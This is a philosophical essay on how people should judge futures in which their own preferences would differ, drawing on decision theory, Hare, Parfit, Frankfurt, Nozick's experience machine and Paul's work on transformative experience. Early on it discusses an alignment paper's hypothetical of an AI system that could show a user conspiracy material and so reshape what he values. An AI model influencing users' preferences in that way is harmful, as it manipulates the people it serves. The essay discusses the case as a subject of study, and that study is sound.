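# Judging One's Own Future from a Different State of Mind

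## The judging mind and the mind that is judged

People often have to judge futures in which they would have different minds. A woman deciding whether to have a child, whether to try heroin, or what instructions to leave for her care in case of dementia is comparing lives in which she would want different things. Once she is living one of those lives, she may judge it quite differently than she did when she chose it. Moral philosophers have written about such cases for decades, but decision theory, the study of rational choice, came to them late. Strohmaier and Messerli write in *Preference Change* (2023) that the field assumed for most of its history that agents' preferences were fixed, and has only recently begun to deal with preferences that change.

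Suppose Marta, whom nobody is manipulating, considers a future in which a man manipulates her. He cuts her off from her friends, feeds her flattery and selected facts, and gradually takes over her decisions, until she lives as he wants her to live. In that future Marta is content, and if an old friend asked whether her life had gone well, she would say yes and mean it. Marta today still rejects that future. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, mention a case like this in half a sentence, as an example of a judgement that may matter a good deal.

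A *standpoint* is the state of mind (the beliefs, desires, values and moods) from which someone makes an evaluation. The *evaluated mind* is the state of mind she would have in the outcome she is judging. In everyday judgements the two are nearly the same. Someone choosing between soup and salad assumes that she will be more or less the same person when she eats. Marta's standpoint is unmanipulated, but she is judging a future in which her mind would be manipulated and content. She can give that contentment some weight, along with the loss of her friends, and still reject that future.

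Carroll and colleagues give an example in which both the judging mind and the judged mind vary. An AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. Bob now wants the system never to show him such material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want the system always to show it to him, even if he were to stop being one. In the model, showing him the material is worth −100 from Bob's present standpoint and +100 from the conspiracy theorist's.

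| Standpoint | What he wants for Bob as he is | What he wants for Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | No conspiracy theories | No conspiracy theories |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | Conspiracy theories | Conspiracy theories |

The answer is the same across each row but differs between rows, so it depends on who is judging and not on Bob's state of mind at the time of viewing. Asking each Bob only what he wants for himself would fill in the top left and bottom right cells and leave the other two empty. Marta's rejection belongs in the top right cell, which is one reason some formal models label each value function with a standpoint.

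### Preferences and how they change

In decision theory, a preference is a comparison. An agent prefers A to B if she wants A more than B, and she is indifferent if she wants them equally. Theorists usually add that preferences should be transitive (whoever prefers Bowie to Britney and Britney to the Bee Gees also prefers Bowie to the Bee Gees) and complete, so that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Completeness is a demanding requirement. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that U(A) is at least as large as U(B) exactly when the agent wants A at least as much as B. Under uncertainty, she calculates an option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a university applicant with a 40 per cent chance of admission, who values admission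 at 20, after accounting for the effort of applying, and rejection at −10. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2 and not applying has 0, so she applies.

That sum uses a single set of utilities. If university would also change what the applicant values, whoever does the sum has to decide whether the 20 reflects the applicant's values now or their values afterwards.

Some changes of preference cause no trouble here. A man who may pick one of two lottery tickets does not care which, until he learns that the left one has the winning number. He then prefers the left one, but only because his information has changed; he always wanted a winning ticket. This is a *derived* preference change. On Strohmaier and Messerli's account, a preference is *fundamental* when none of the agent's other preferences grounds or justifies it, even with the help of her beliefs. A fundamental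 preference change occurs when at least one such preference appears, disappears or alters. Their example is an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after learning from a letter that a loved one has died. She too has gained information, but it changes what she likes without giving her a reason, in terms of anything else she wants, to avoid company.

Marta's manipulator could change either her beliefs or her values. If he has merely lied to her, so that she believes her old friends despise her, she wants to avoid them because of a false belief, and anyone who wants to discount her later approval can point to the lie. If he has changed what she cares about, she would go on wanting his direction even if she knew every fact. There may then be no error to correct, and her earlier and later selves disagree about values. Real manipulation presumably does some of both, and the two are hard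 to separate. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the broad term "cognitive state" for everything in a person that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and emotions, although they would rather not count a mere change of belief as a change in what she wants.

Some economists have denied that fundamental preferences change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that tastes are stable over time and the same for everyone. In their model, a heroin addict's tastes stay the same. He wants a commodity that they call euphoria, and he uses heroin to produce it. Consuming euphoria now reduces his future stock of "euphoria capital", which makes euphoria more costly to produce later. Because his demand hardly responds to the cost, he uses more and more heroin. They explain fashion in a similar way. On this account, people gave up shoulder pads because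 the pads stopped supplying the social distinction they had wanted all along, rather than because they came to dislike the look.

If that were true of Marta, her two selves would want the same basic things, and the only puzzle would be which of them has the better information. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that the strategy works in every case. Heroin acts on the nervous system, which is also the physical basis of preferences, so we should expect it to change them, and Stigler and Becker offer no argument against that causal story. The fixed-taste model is also less simple than it first looks. It has to assume euphoria, euphoria capital and inelastic demand, and the philosopher Richard Bradley objected that such assumptions can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. The point about the nervous system seems stronger, since one can nearly always write down some fixed-taste model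 that fits the behaviour. Still, Stigler and Becker may well be right about the shoulder pads, and Strohmaier and Messerli concede that it is too easy to invoke preference change whenever a puzzle turns up.

### Preferences about later times

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the moral philosopher R. M. Hare sorted preferences by when a person has them and what time they are about. A *now-for-now* preference is one a person has now about the present. A *now-for-then* preference is one she has now about a later time. A *then-for-then* preference is one she will have at that later time about what happens then. Marta's rejection expresses a now-for-then preference, and her later approval expresses a then-for-then one.

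Two preferences that point in opposite directions need not conflict. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, has an example of a professor who would like to cycle to his office, with strength 4, while two students waiting there would rather he came by car, with strengths 3 and 2. Hare's method asks the professor to imagine himself in each student's place, with that student's desires. Hare thought that the professor would thereby acquire the students' preferences and could balance all three as if they were competing wishes of his own: 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so he should drive. Rabinowicz points out a gap. One of the three preferences is about the actual situation and the others are about imaginary situations in which the professor is a student, and cycling today frustrates nothing that he wants for those. Marta's two preferences do compete, at least once the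 future in question arrives, because they are about the same months of the same life. (If she avoids that future, the later preference never comes into existence, and it is unclear whether she has frustrated anything.)

Hare's rule for such conflicts was that a prudent person has an overriding preference now for satisfying her now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as fully as possible. The rule omits now-for-then preferences, so they carry no weight of their own. On a literal reading, Marta should count how content she would be and set aside her present objection to being content in that way.

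He also believed that full knowledge would change her mind. According to a principle that Rabinowicz, following Allan Gibbard, calls Conditional Reflection, someone who fully knows what she would prefer in a hypothetical case must already have an equally strong matching preference about that case. Hare took this to be part of the meaning of "I", because calling an imagined person "I" partly means taking that person's side. If he was right, Marta resists what her later self would want only because she has not fully understood what it would be like to be that later self.

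Rabinowicz's counterexample is a decent person who knows that she would wish to cause pain if she had a sadistic disposition. This knowledge does not make her now wish to cause pain in the event that she becomes a sadist. She regards the hypothetical preference as corrupt and does not endorse it. So the principle needs at least a qualification for corrupted preferences, and Rabinowicz suggests treating it as a requirement of rationality, perhaps one for ideally self-integrated people, rather than as a truth about meaning. The counterexample seems decisive against the unqualified version, but the qualified version lets a person decide from her present standpoint which preferences are corrupt. Marta can dismiss her later approval as corrupt, and the later Marta could dismiss today's objection in the same way. Hare needed the principle for a larger argument from the nature of moral language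 to utilitarianism, which is also disputed. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends only a restricted version, which does not establish utilitarian conclusions by itself.

A simpler reason for ignoring Marta's present preference is that it will have lapsed by the time the future arrives. For some preferences this is a good reason. A man who wants tea tomorrow wants it on the assumption that he will still like tea, so bringing him a cup does him no good if he wakes up hating it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls such desires conditional on their own persistence. His example is wanting to swim later, when the moon rises, but only if one still wants to swim then. Desires that people have because they expect satisfaction are often of this kind, because the satisfaction depends on still having the desire.

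Other desires are not conditional on our still having them later. Someone who has made a promise may want to keep it even if she stops caring about it. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her life's ambitions. He comes to want very much for her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will not last. The clearest examples are desires about what happens after one's own death. A person who believes that death is the end cannot want such things only on condition that she will still want them when they happen.

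A person can find out which kind a desire is by asking whether they want the thing even if they later stop wanting it. Some of Marta's objections to the manipulated life are probably conditional. The evenings look dull to her now, but they would not be dull to the person spending them. Her wish that nobody take over her mind is different, because she foresees that she would stop objecting to the takeover, and that is part of what she objects to now.

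An unconditional desire may not bind a person for good. Parfit imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he help save it, and that he pays regularly into a preservation fund. Then a new passion takes hold of him and he stops caring about Venice. If a person has most reason to do whatever best fulfils the desires of her whole life, with past, present and future desires weighted equally, his fifty years of strong desire may outweigh the few years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, but this is hard to believe when he does not want to pay and never will again.

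One possible reply is that a person may ignore desires that he lost by changing his mind about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible, except in a minority of cases where we regard the change of mind as a corruption. But he notes that a similar claim applies to the future. If a person may ignore past desires because they rest on values he now rejects, it is hard to see why he must give full weight to future desires that also rest on values he now rejects. Marta could use this argument to give her later approval less than full weight.

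### Three questions about Marta's judgement

Marta may not be able to make an informed judgement, because she has never had the manipulated mind. She can list its beliefs and guess at its moods, but she may have to live that life to learn how it would seem from the inside. Philosophers call this the problem of transformative experience.

It is unclear whether Marta has a real preference. On a view that long dominated economics, to say that an agent prefers one option to another is only to say that she never picks the other when both are available. Manipulators do not usually offer their victims the choice, so on that view it is doubtful that Marta has a preference here. Strohmaier and Messerli hold instead that preferences are mental states, which cause choices when the occasion arises. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, a person can also have preferences about any proposition,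 whether or not she can do anything about it. Marta could have a preference on these accounts, but they do not show that she does. Her ranking of lives may be incomplete at this point, and her "no" may be a reflexive reaction to the word "manipulation".

Does the earlier judgment have authority over the later one? Economists who model a person as a series of selves face the same problem, and Mitrouchev and Buonomo argue that an account of what makes somebody the same person over time can help decide which self's preference should prevail. Parfit quotes a case from Thomas Nagel that involves no manipulator. A man who now values risk and strong emotions expects to value security and status in twenty years. He may be so convinced that these future values are worthless that he gives them no claim on him now, or he may treat both sets of values as preferences and let each give him reasons. Marta's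 case differs because somebody else would cause the change for his own ends. That may discredit her later approval by itself, or only if the manipulation has also damaged her ability to judge.

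## Preferences about which mind to have

Marta objects to the manipulated life partly because she would lose her friends and perhaps her savings. Suppose the manipulator leaves both alone and only makes her want whatever he wants for her. If she still objects, she is rejecting the state of mind itself, much as someone might refuse to become cruel even if she could never act cruelly.

### Wanting to want

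Harry Frankfurt supplied most of the vocabulary for such preferences in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or lack some other desire. One of his examples is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug but does not want to take it. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

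Unlike the doctor, who wants a craving because of its effects, Frankfurt's unwilling addict already has a craving and wants to be rid of its control over what he does. He also desires to refrain, and he wants that desire to determine his action, but he takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt thinks this addict can meaningfully say that he takes it against his will. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but does not care which of his desires he acts on. A third is glad of his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. All three take the drug, so anyone who inferred their preferences from their choices would treat them as having the same preferences.

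An unwilling addict may object to the craving itself or only to what it does to him. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) describes a mother, Sharon, who enjoys smoking marijuana but wants to lose the desire because she thinks she would be a better mother without it. Her second-order desire is really about her children. To find out whether someone rejects a craving itself, we have to ask whether they would still want to lose it if it had no bad effects.

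Gary Watson raised a different worry in *Free Agency* (1975), which is that a second-order desire is just another desire. If having a craving is not enough to make it what the addict really wants, it is hard to see why having a wish to be rid of the craving should be enough to make that what he really wants. A third-order desire could back up the wish, but that desire would then need a fourth-order one to back it up. Frankfurt had said that a person ends the series by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires, and Watson replied that refusing to go any higher is arbitrary.

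Peeters recounts two further attempts by Frankfurt to stop the regress. In the first, Frankfurt compared deciding to stop reflecting on a desire with deciding to stop checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking it for ever, but he may reasonably stop once he sees no conflict among his results and expects none. Likewise, a person who has thought about a desire and found no conflict or doubt can stop there and make it his own. Later, in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt appealed to what he called satisfaction, a state in which nothing in a person's mind inclines him to change it. Greenspan reads his related demand for wholeheartedness as another way of stopping the regress.

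Peeters finds the demand for a decision too strong and the demand for satisfaction too weak. He supports the first objection with David Velleman's discussion of the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. On Velleman's reading, the patient made himself ill by disowning the hatred, which is roughly what people in conflict should do on Frankfurt's account. The demand for satisfaction would be a poor guide for Marta because, once the manipulator has finished, nothing in her inclines her to change, so she would count as satisfied with the desires he gave her.

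Scanlon separates whether someone is responsible for a desire from whether the desire is truly part of him. A desire may be part of him because of its role in his life or its connection with his other desires, whether or not he freely adopted it. That seems right, and it means that a higher-order desire should not always take priority over the desire it opposes. For example, a man whose upbringing makes him ashamed of loving another man might want not to want his partner. But his love may be connected with nearly everything else he cares about, and his shame with very little.

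In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George uses second-order preferences to argue that competitive markets are much worse at giving people the preferences they would prefer to have than at selling them what they already prefer at prices they are willing to pay, which is what economists usually praise markets for. An advertiser who creates a craving pays for the airtime but pays nothing to the viewer who would rather not have it, much as a factory may pollute a river without paying anyone downstream. Suppose, with invented figures, that an advertisement makes a woman crave crisps, that the firm earns £2 a week from her as a result, and that she would have paid £3 a week to stay indifferent to them. Judged by her new tastes, each packet she buys leaves her better off. But the advertisement costs her more than the firm gains, and she cannot buy her old taste back because nobody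 sells it.

The regress is less of a problem for this version than for Frankfurt's. The argument requires only a loss that she would pay to avoid, whether or not the higher preference expresses her true self, so a third-order preference matters only if it changes what she would pay. But if the advertisement also makes her glad to crave crisps, she would pay nothing afterwards to lose the craving, and a measure based on her later preferences would show no loss.

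### Parfit's harmless addiction

Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* removes most of the usual harms of addiction. Someone injects you with a drug that gives you an extremely strong desire for another injection every morning for the rest of your life. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself. The desire becomes very painful if you do not fulfil it within an hour, but you have ample supplies, so this never happens. You spend the rest of each day as you do now. Parfit supposes that you would not welcome an offer of this drug and would always regret the addiction, though fairly mildly. You dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and you have to remember to carry the drug around.

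A *summative* theory holds that a life goes better the more desire satisfaction it contains in total, with stronger desires counting for more. Suppose that your present desire not to become an addict has a strength of 20. If you escape the injection, you satisfy it, for a score of +20. If you become an addict you frustrate it, for −20, but each morning you satisfy a craving of strength 8 while frustrating a wish of strength 2 to be cured. After n mornings the addicted life scores

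8n − 2n − 20 = 6n − 20.

On the sixth morning the addicted life scores 16, and the other life is still ahead. On the seventh the addicted life scores 22 and overtakes it, and after a year it scores 2,170. Someone might object that the person without the addiction should also get 2 points a day for satisfying her continuing wish to be free of it. Her score on morning n is then 20 + 2n, and the addicted life overtakes it on the eleventh morning instead. As long as the daily craving is much stronger than the daily regret, the life without the drug ends up with the lower score.

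So a summative theorist has to say that whoever injects you is doing you a favour. Parfit's alternative is to consult *global* preferences, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You can prefer a life without cravings to one containing thousands of satisfied cravings. On a global theory, that preference determines which life is better for you, however many cravings are satisfied in the other. Parfit makes a similar point about length of life. If each year of a barely worthwhile life adds a little satisfaction, enough such years will add up to more than fifty excellent ones, but a person who knows what both lives contain may still prefer the fifty years.

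It would be simpler to keep adding up fulfilled desires but ignore any that the person would rather not have. That handles the addict's case, but it also excludes thirst. A man lost in the desert would much rather not be thirsty, yet water plainly does him good. A global theory can account for this, since he prefers a life in which he drinks to one in which he keeps wanting to.

Parfit's case is favourable to theories based on global preferences because the injection does not change the addict's global preference not to be addicted. A drug that also made her glad to be an addict would change that preference, and such a theory would then need a rule for whether her preference before or after the injection counts.

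### Does a new satisfied desire benefit anyone?

The mistake may come earlier, in giving the addict 8 points for satisfying a desire she did not need to have. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. It is hard to see what good we have done her. Fehige concludes that a frustrated preference is bad, while a satisfied one is no better than having no preference at all. On that view the addicted life scores −20 − 2n and refusal scores 0, so taking the drug is worse from the first day. But the rule also implies that a happy person with one small frustrated wish is worse off than someone who wants nothing, and that in one respect it would have been better if she had never existed. Few people will accept these implications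 to get the right answer about addiction.

On a milder view, it is good to satisfy the preferences people already have, but neither good nor bad in itself to create new preferences and satisfy them. Jan Narveson took a similar position on population in 1973, that we should make people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. A shy man who wants to make friends may still have good reason to acquire a taste for parties, because it would serve a desire he already has.

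Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that one can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. She argues that the second can sometimes be the morally right aim. This may be true for a widower who longs for his wife year after year. If he wants the longing to ease, even someone who counts only his existing preferences can approve of helping that happen. The disputed cases are those in which the person is not mistaken about the facts and does not want the change, but will be glad of it later.

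Richard Arneson gives a case of this kind in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006). A man is married to Sam, close to particular friends and relatives, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would wipe out these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, which are easier desires to satisfy. He is not deceived about anything, and we can add that he would never regret taking the pill. Suppose that his present desires have a total strength of 50, and that his life satisfies 40 of this and frustrates 10, for a score of 30. If the new desires have a total strength of 45 and he satisfies them all, his score with the pill is 15 higher, even though his desires are weaker overall. If we subtract 50 for the attachments the pill destroys, his score is lower with the pill than without it, but a long enough life of satisfied television-watching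 could make up the difference.

In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), John Rawls objected that theories with this result treat people as "bare persons", who will give up any attachment or loyalty if another set of aims promises more satisfaction overall. Someone who loved Sam on those terms would be ready to drop Sam for any pill with a better score. Perhaps some people are like that, and care more about being satisfied than about anything that satisfies them. For the rest of us, the score seems to measure something we don't especially want.

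### Valuing the satisfaction or valuing the thing

In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) ask what has value when value depends on preferences. On the *satisfaction* reading, which Österberg defended, it is valuable that people get what they prefer. On the *object* reading, which Rabinowicz defended, the things they prefer are valuable. If people want a rainforest to survive for its own sake, the first reading places value on their getting their wish and the second on the rainforest itself.

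In *Värde grundat på preferens*, Rabinowicz (1996) gives several reasons to reject the satisfaction reading, which places all value in the satisfaction of preferences. A man who is curious about the theory of relativity wants to understand it. He may not care at all about also having satisfied a desire, so a theory that places all the value in that satisfaction misses what motivates him. Rabinowicz also adapts Joseph Butler's criticism of hedonism, arguing that if our only preference were that our preferences be satisfied, we would have no preferences to satisfy. The satisfaction reading therefore depends on people's ordinary attachments while denying that the things they are attached to have any value.

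If people became indifferent to the rainforest, then on the satisfaction reading its survival would no longer have the value of satisfying anyone's wish for it. But many people now want the forest to survive even if everyone stops caring, and this actual preference counts on the object reading. Van Roojen (1996) observes that the two readings can therefore lead to opposite advice about situations where people's preferences are different. In the terms used earlier, Rabinowicz keeps the standpoint fixed and varies the mind being evaluated.

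The satisfaction reading treats the marriage and the television in Arneson's pill case as two sources of the same good, and recommends whichever produces more of it. On the object reading, the value from the man's present standpoint lies in Sam, his friends and philosophy, and he has no reason to care that a later version of himself would be pleased with something else. Rabinowicz and Österberg connect the readings with two attitudes a friend might take. A participant takes on the man's preferences and so comes to value his marriage. A benevolent spectator wishes him well without necessarily wanting what he wants, and may see nothing wrong with the pill. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) doubt this account of the spectator. They ask why he should go on caring that people get what they want if detachment makes him stop caring about the things themselves.

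The object reading does not solve the problem by itself. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, prefers it as an account of what is good for a person because it lets people make things good for themselves by caring about them. Anyone who defends the satisfaction reading by saying that we want our desires satisfied has to explain why satisfying *that* desire is good, and Van Weelden sees a regress starting there too. But he points out that the two readings need not disagree about how well off anybody is. If a thing is good for you whenever you desire it, then television is good for the man once he has swallowed the pill, on either reading.

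Van Weelden notes that either reading can also include a rule that a desire counts only while the person still has it. Under this rule, the end of the marriage is no loss to the pill-taker once he has stopped loving Sam. If the rule is left out, his old love can still count against the new life, as fifty years of caring about Venice might count in Parfit's earlier example.

Rabinowicz protects the marriage in his version by further claiming that only actual preferences count. In the rainforest case, those preferences are clear because nobody is about to stop caring. The pill is harder because the man's choice determines what his actual preferences will be. If he refuses it, he only ever has preferences that favour refusing, but if he takes it, he acquires preferences that favour having taken it, and these are then as actual as the old ones. Rabinowicz allows that treating a different set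 of preferences as the actual ones could yield a different set of values. This gives the man two consistent answers, like the two rows for Bob and the conspiracy theories, and no way to choose between them.

A natural response is to count only the preferences a person has at the moment of choice. This protects Sam, but it also lets a twenty-year-old ignore everything she will predictably want at sixty, even if her preferences will change without anyone's interference. Counting the preferences a person will have whichever option is chosen would include the sixty-year-old's wishes and still exclude those produced by the pill. But this rule is hard to apply to children, since many of a child's future interests depend on what her parents decide to teach her. We could also count the preferences a person would have if we did nothing. But suppose someone is about to swallow the pill by accident,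 thinking it is a sweet. If we do nothing, he will have the preferences the pill produces, so this rule gives us no reason to warn him.

In his dissertation *Changing preferences*, Krister Bykvist argues against excluding preferences because of when they occur or because they depend on the choice. He claims that such rules lack moral appeal and do not fit a theory that judges acts by their consequences. He also argues that theories of the kind that go with the object reading have implausible results when preferences change, so a preference utilitarian has good reason to accept the satisfaction reading. McNaughton and Garrard would say that the object reading was never a theory of welfare, since it allows a world to have value even if nobody there has any preferences to satisfy. If they are right, the man may have a reason to stay with Sam that has nothing to do with his own good. Van Roojen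 leaves more room for a welfare version, in which the desired things themselves make up a person's good. But he thinks this version fits best with letting people's different desires count in different circumstances, which would mean the television counts again.

None of these restrictions looks acceptable as a general rule. A defender of the man's marriage might say, with some justification, that he doesn't need one in order to refuse. He has these attachments now, he would keep them if left alone, he understands the offer, and he does not want to lose them. The longing widower, the child and the twenty-year-old each lack at least one of those features. Anyone who wants to give him the pill for his own good has to rely entirely on desires that the pill would create.

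### The experience machine

Arneson's man cares about Sam and would not accept contentment as a substitute. How many people are like him is partly an empirical question, and the usual test is a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it, neuropsychologists can give you any experiences you like by stimulating your brain while you float in a tank. You might seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not know you were in the tank. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and he expects you to refuse. He says people want to do certain things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that other people did not manufacture.

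Unlike Arneson's pill, the machine can leave your desires as they were and deceive you about whether you have satisfied them. The would-be novelist in the tank still wants to write a novel and has not written one. A summative theory that counts only real satisfaction can therefore reject the machine while recommending the pill. The machine is instead an objection to the view that nothing matters to a person except how life feels from the inside.

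People might refuse to connect to Nozick's experience machine because they already live in reality and tend to prefer whatever arrangement they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been connected to an experience machine all their lives by mistake, and could now stay connected or leave. In one version, they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 87 per cent chose to stay connected. In another, they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and half chose to stay. When students were told only that their real life was unlike the one they had known, 46 per cent chose to stay.

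If contact with reality mattered to people as much as Nozick thought, far more of them should have left the machine in the last two versions. De Brigard took the results to show that many people are averse to giving up the life they are used to, whether it is virtual or real. That is a fair reading, but the results give little support to the view that only feelings matter, since half the students turned down a rich artist's life in Monaco, which presumably feels rather good. It is also not obvious that this aversion should be called a "bias". A woman who leaves the machine loses her children as she has known them, and she may love them even though a computer produced them. Her reason for staying would be much like the reason the man in Arneson's example has for refusing the pill.

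Dan Weijers tried to remove the effect of familiarity in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). When he gave students a version of Nozick's original choice, 84 per cent preferred reality. Some of them gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the danger that the machine would break down, so the figure does not measure concern for reality alone. He then wrote a scenario about a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, and asked what would be best for the stranger. Neither life is more familiar to the stranger, and the participants have no stake in either. Their answers were split almost evenly.

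Asking about a stranger reduces status quo bias, but it also changes the question, because participants no longer consult their own attachments. As Rabinowicz and Österberg's spectator illustrates, people can wish somebody well without caring about the things he cares about. So the even split may partly reflect what people think is good for others in general. It still counts against using Nozick's example as a knockdown argument. The preference for reality falls from more than four in five participants to about half when the experimenter changes who is choosing and what that person is used to, so we can't expect every reasonable person to share it.

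Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven returned to the original scenario in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018). About seven in ten of their participants refused the machine, a smaller majority than Weijers found. They also asked about pills instead of a tank. Roughly half of the participants were willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and nearly nine in ten would take one that improved their overall functioning. Some of the resistance to Nozick's machine is evidently to the tank and electrodes. The popularity of the second pill suggests that most people do not mind altering their own minds if they remain in the real world and get better at living in it. The participants had not tried any of these options, so they were guessing about all of them.

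## Predicting how another state of mind will value things

People's guesses about the experience machine had no consequences, but prospective parents have to guess about a life they may really lead. They can read about sleepless nights and look after a nephew for a weekend, yet they do not know what having their own child would be like or how much it would change what they care about.

### Paul's argument

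In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, L. A. Paul (2015) calls an experience *epistemically transformative* for someone who cannot know what it is like until she has had it. An experience is *personally transformative* if it radically changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child is usually both. She argues that people deciding whether to have one don't know what it will be like, and that this ignorance prevents them from choosing rationally in the way most of them try to.

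Paul bases her argument on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour. When Mary walks out and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Paul adds that until then Mary cannot tell whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, or how strong the feeling will be, so she cannot know what seeing red will be worth to her. Paul thinks a childless person is in the same position about parenthood.

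1. Choosing rationally, by the ordinary standard, means giving each possible outcome at least a rough value and taking the option with the highest expected utility.
2. People who decide about children in the usual way take the value of each outcome from what living through it would be like for them. This is its *subjective value*.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a first child before having one.
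4. A person who does not know what an outcome would be like has no rational basis for giving it a subjective value.
5. People who decide in the usual way therefore cannot rationally choose to have a first child, and they cannot rationally choose to stay childless either.

The conclusion does not rule out other ways of choosing. Someone might still rationally have a child because she needs an heir. Paul accepts that a couple may guess the value correctly, but she would call that luck. She admits that the conclusion has a disturbing consequence. If a woman who cannot have children grieves because she thinks having them would have been best by her own subjective values, her grief is not rational, although Paul does not call it wrong or blameworthy.

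Decision theorists have rules for choosing under ignorance, but Paul thinks these do not help, because they remove the need for probabilities but not for values. The *maximin* rule tells a person to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A cautious diner in the American Midwest can use it to choose the plain steak over the seafood, since she has eaten both before and knows how bad each can be. But a visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite does not know how bad it could be, and so cannot use the rule to choose between Vegemite and marmalade.

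Critics have concentrated on the fourth step. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that nobody can fully know a new experience in advance, but deny that this prevents a person from estimating its value. Few of us know what a year of solitary confinement is like, but we can still tell it would be bad. What an experience is like differs from how much it is worth to someone, since two people can taste the same salt and only one of them may enjoy it.

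Dougherty and colleagues also point out that Paul's argument would extend to everyday choices. A woman who accepts a first date may think there is a tiny chance that she will end up having children with the man. If she can't assign a value to parenthood, she can't calculate the expected value of the date either. This is a good reason to suspect a mistake in the argument. Paul's later work focuses on high-stakes choices where other people's reports conflict and the experience may change what a person most wants. Dougherty and colleagues agree that such choices are hard, but they attribute the difficulty to the conflicting evidence and changing preferences, which cause problems for decision theory whether or not the experience is new.

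### What other people can tell us

Dougherty and colleagues imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet, where customers undergo an experience that almost nobody has had before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them say the experience was well worth having, so Mary can rationally go in without any idea of what is inside. Reports can also be useful when they conflict. If half of those who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can give each reaction a probability of one half and decide whether to take the risk.

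A person can sometimes choose a new life rationally while knowing very little about it, because she knows how bad her present life is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes McKinnon's case of someone considering a gender transition who is severely depressed and at risk of suicide. Her present life may be bad enough to make transitioning rational, even if she doesn't know what life afterward will be like.

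Parenthood is closer to the durian example than to the closet example. Paul cites survey research by Robin Simon and Ranae Evenson in which no group of parents reported greater emotional well-being than people without children, not even those whose children had grown up and left. Other results are more mixed, and one study found greater life satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. Paul says that if prospective parents simply followed the balance of this evidence, they would all remain childless, whatever they felt about it. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of the statistics. This seems bizarre to Paul because Sally ignores her own preferences.

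But Sally may be consulting the statistics because she cares about her own preferences and wants to know whether a child would satisfy them, as Dougherty and colleagues say in effect. Her real difficulty is that the surveys compare parents with childless people, while she needs to compare her life with a child to her life without one. Most parents wanted children and many childless people did not, so the average gap between the groups could be quite different from the difference a child would make to her.

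Sarah Moss has a related worry about reference classes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, which uses invented figures, half of the women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who is unsure whether she will have an epidural does not know that her own chance is one half. Prospective parents may likewise belong to some unusual group without realising it, which should make them less confident in any particular probability. But a person who learns that nearly everyone in her situation regrets a choice still has some reason to expect that she would too, even if she might be an exception.

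### Working from what one already knows

People can also reason from their own past. A kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children and watching them grow, and doesn't much mind the mess, has some evidence about how parenthood would suit him. Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) built a computational model of this kind of reasoning. In their simplest case, a person who has eaten only green and red grapes comes across a yellow one. She groups it with the other grapes, expects it to taste roughly like them, and so expects to like it about as much. If she had never eaten a grape, she could reason from other fruit instead. The broader the category she has to use, the less her experience helps her predict, and someone deaf from birth may have no experience close enough to hearing to predict what it would be like.

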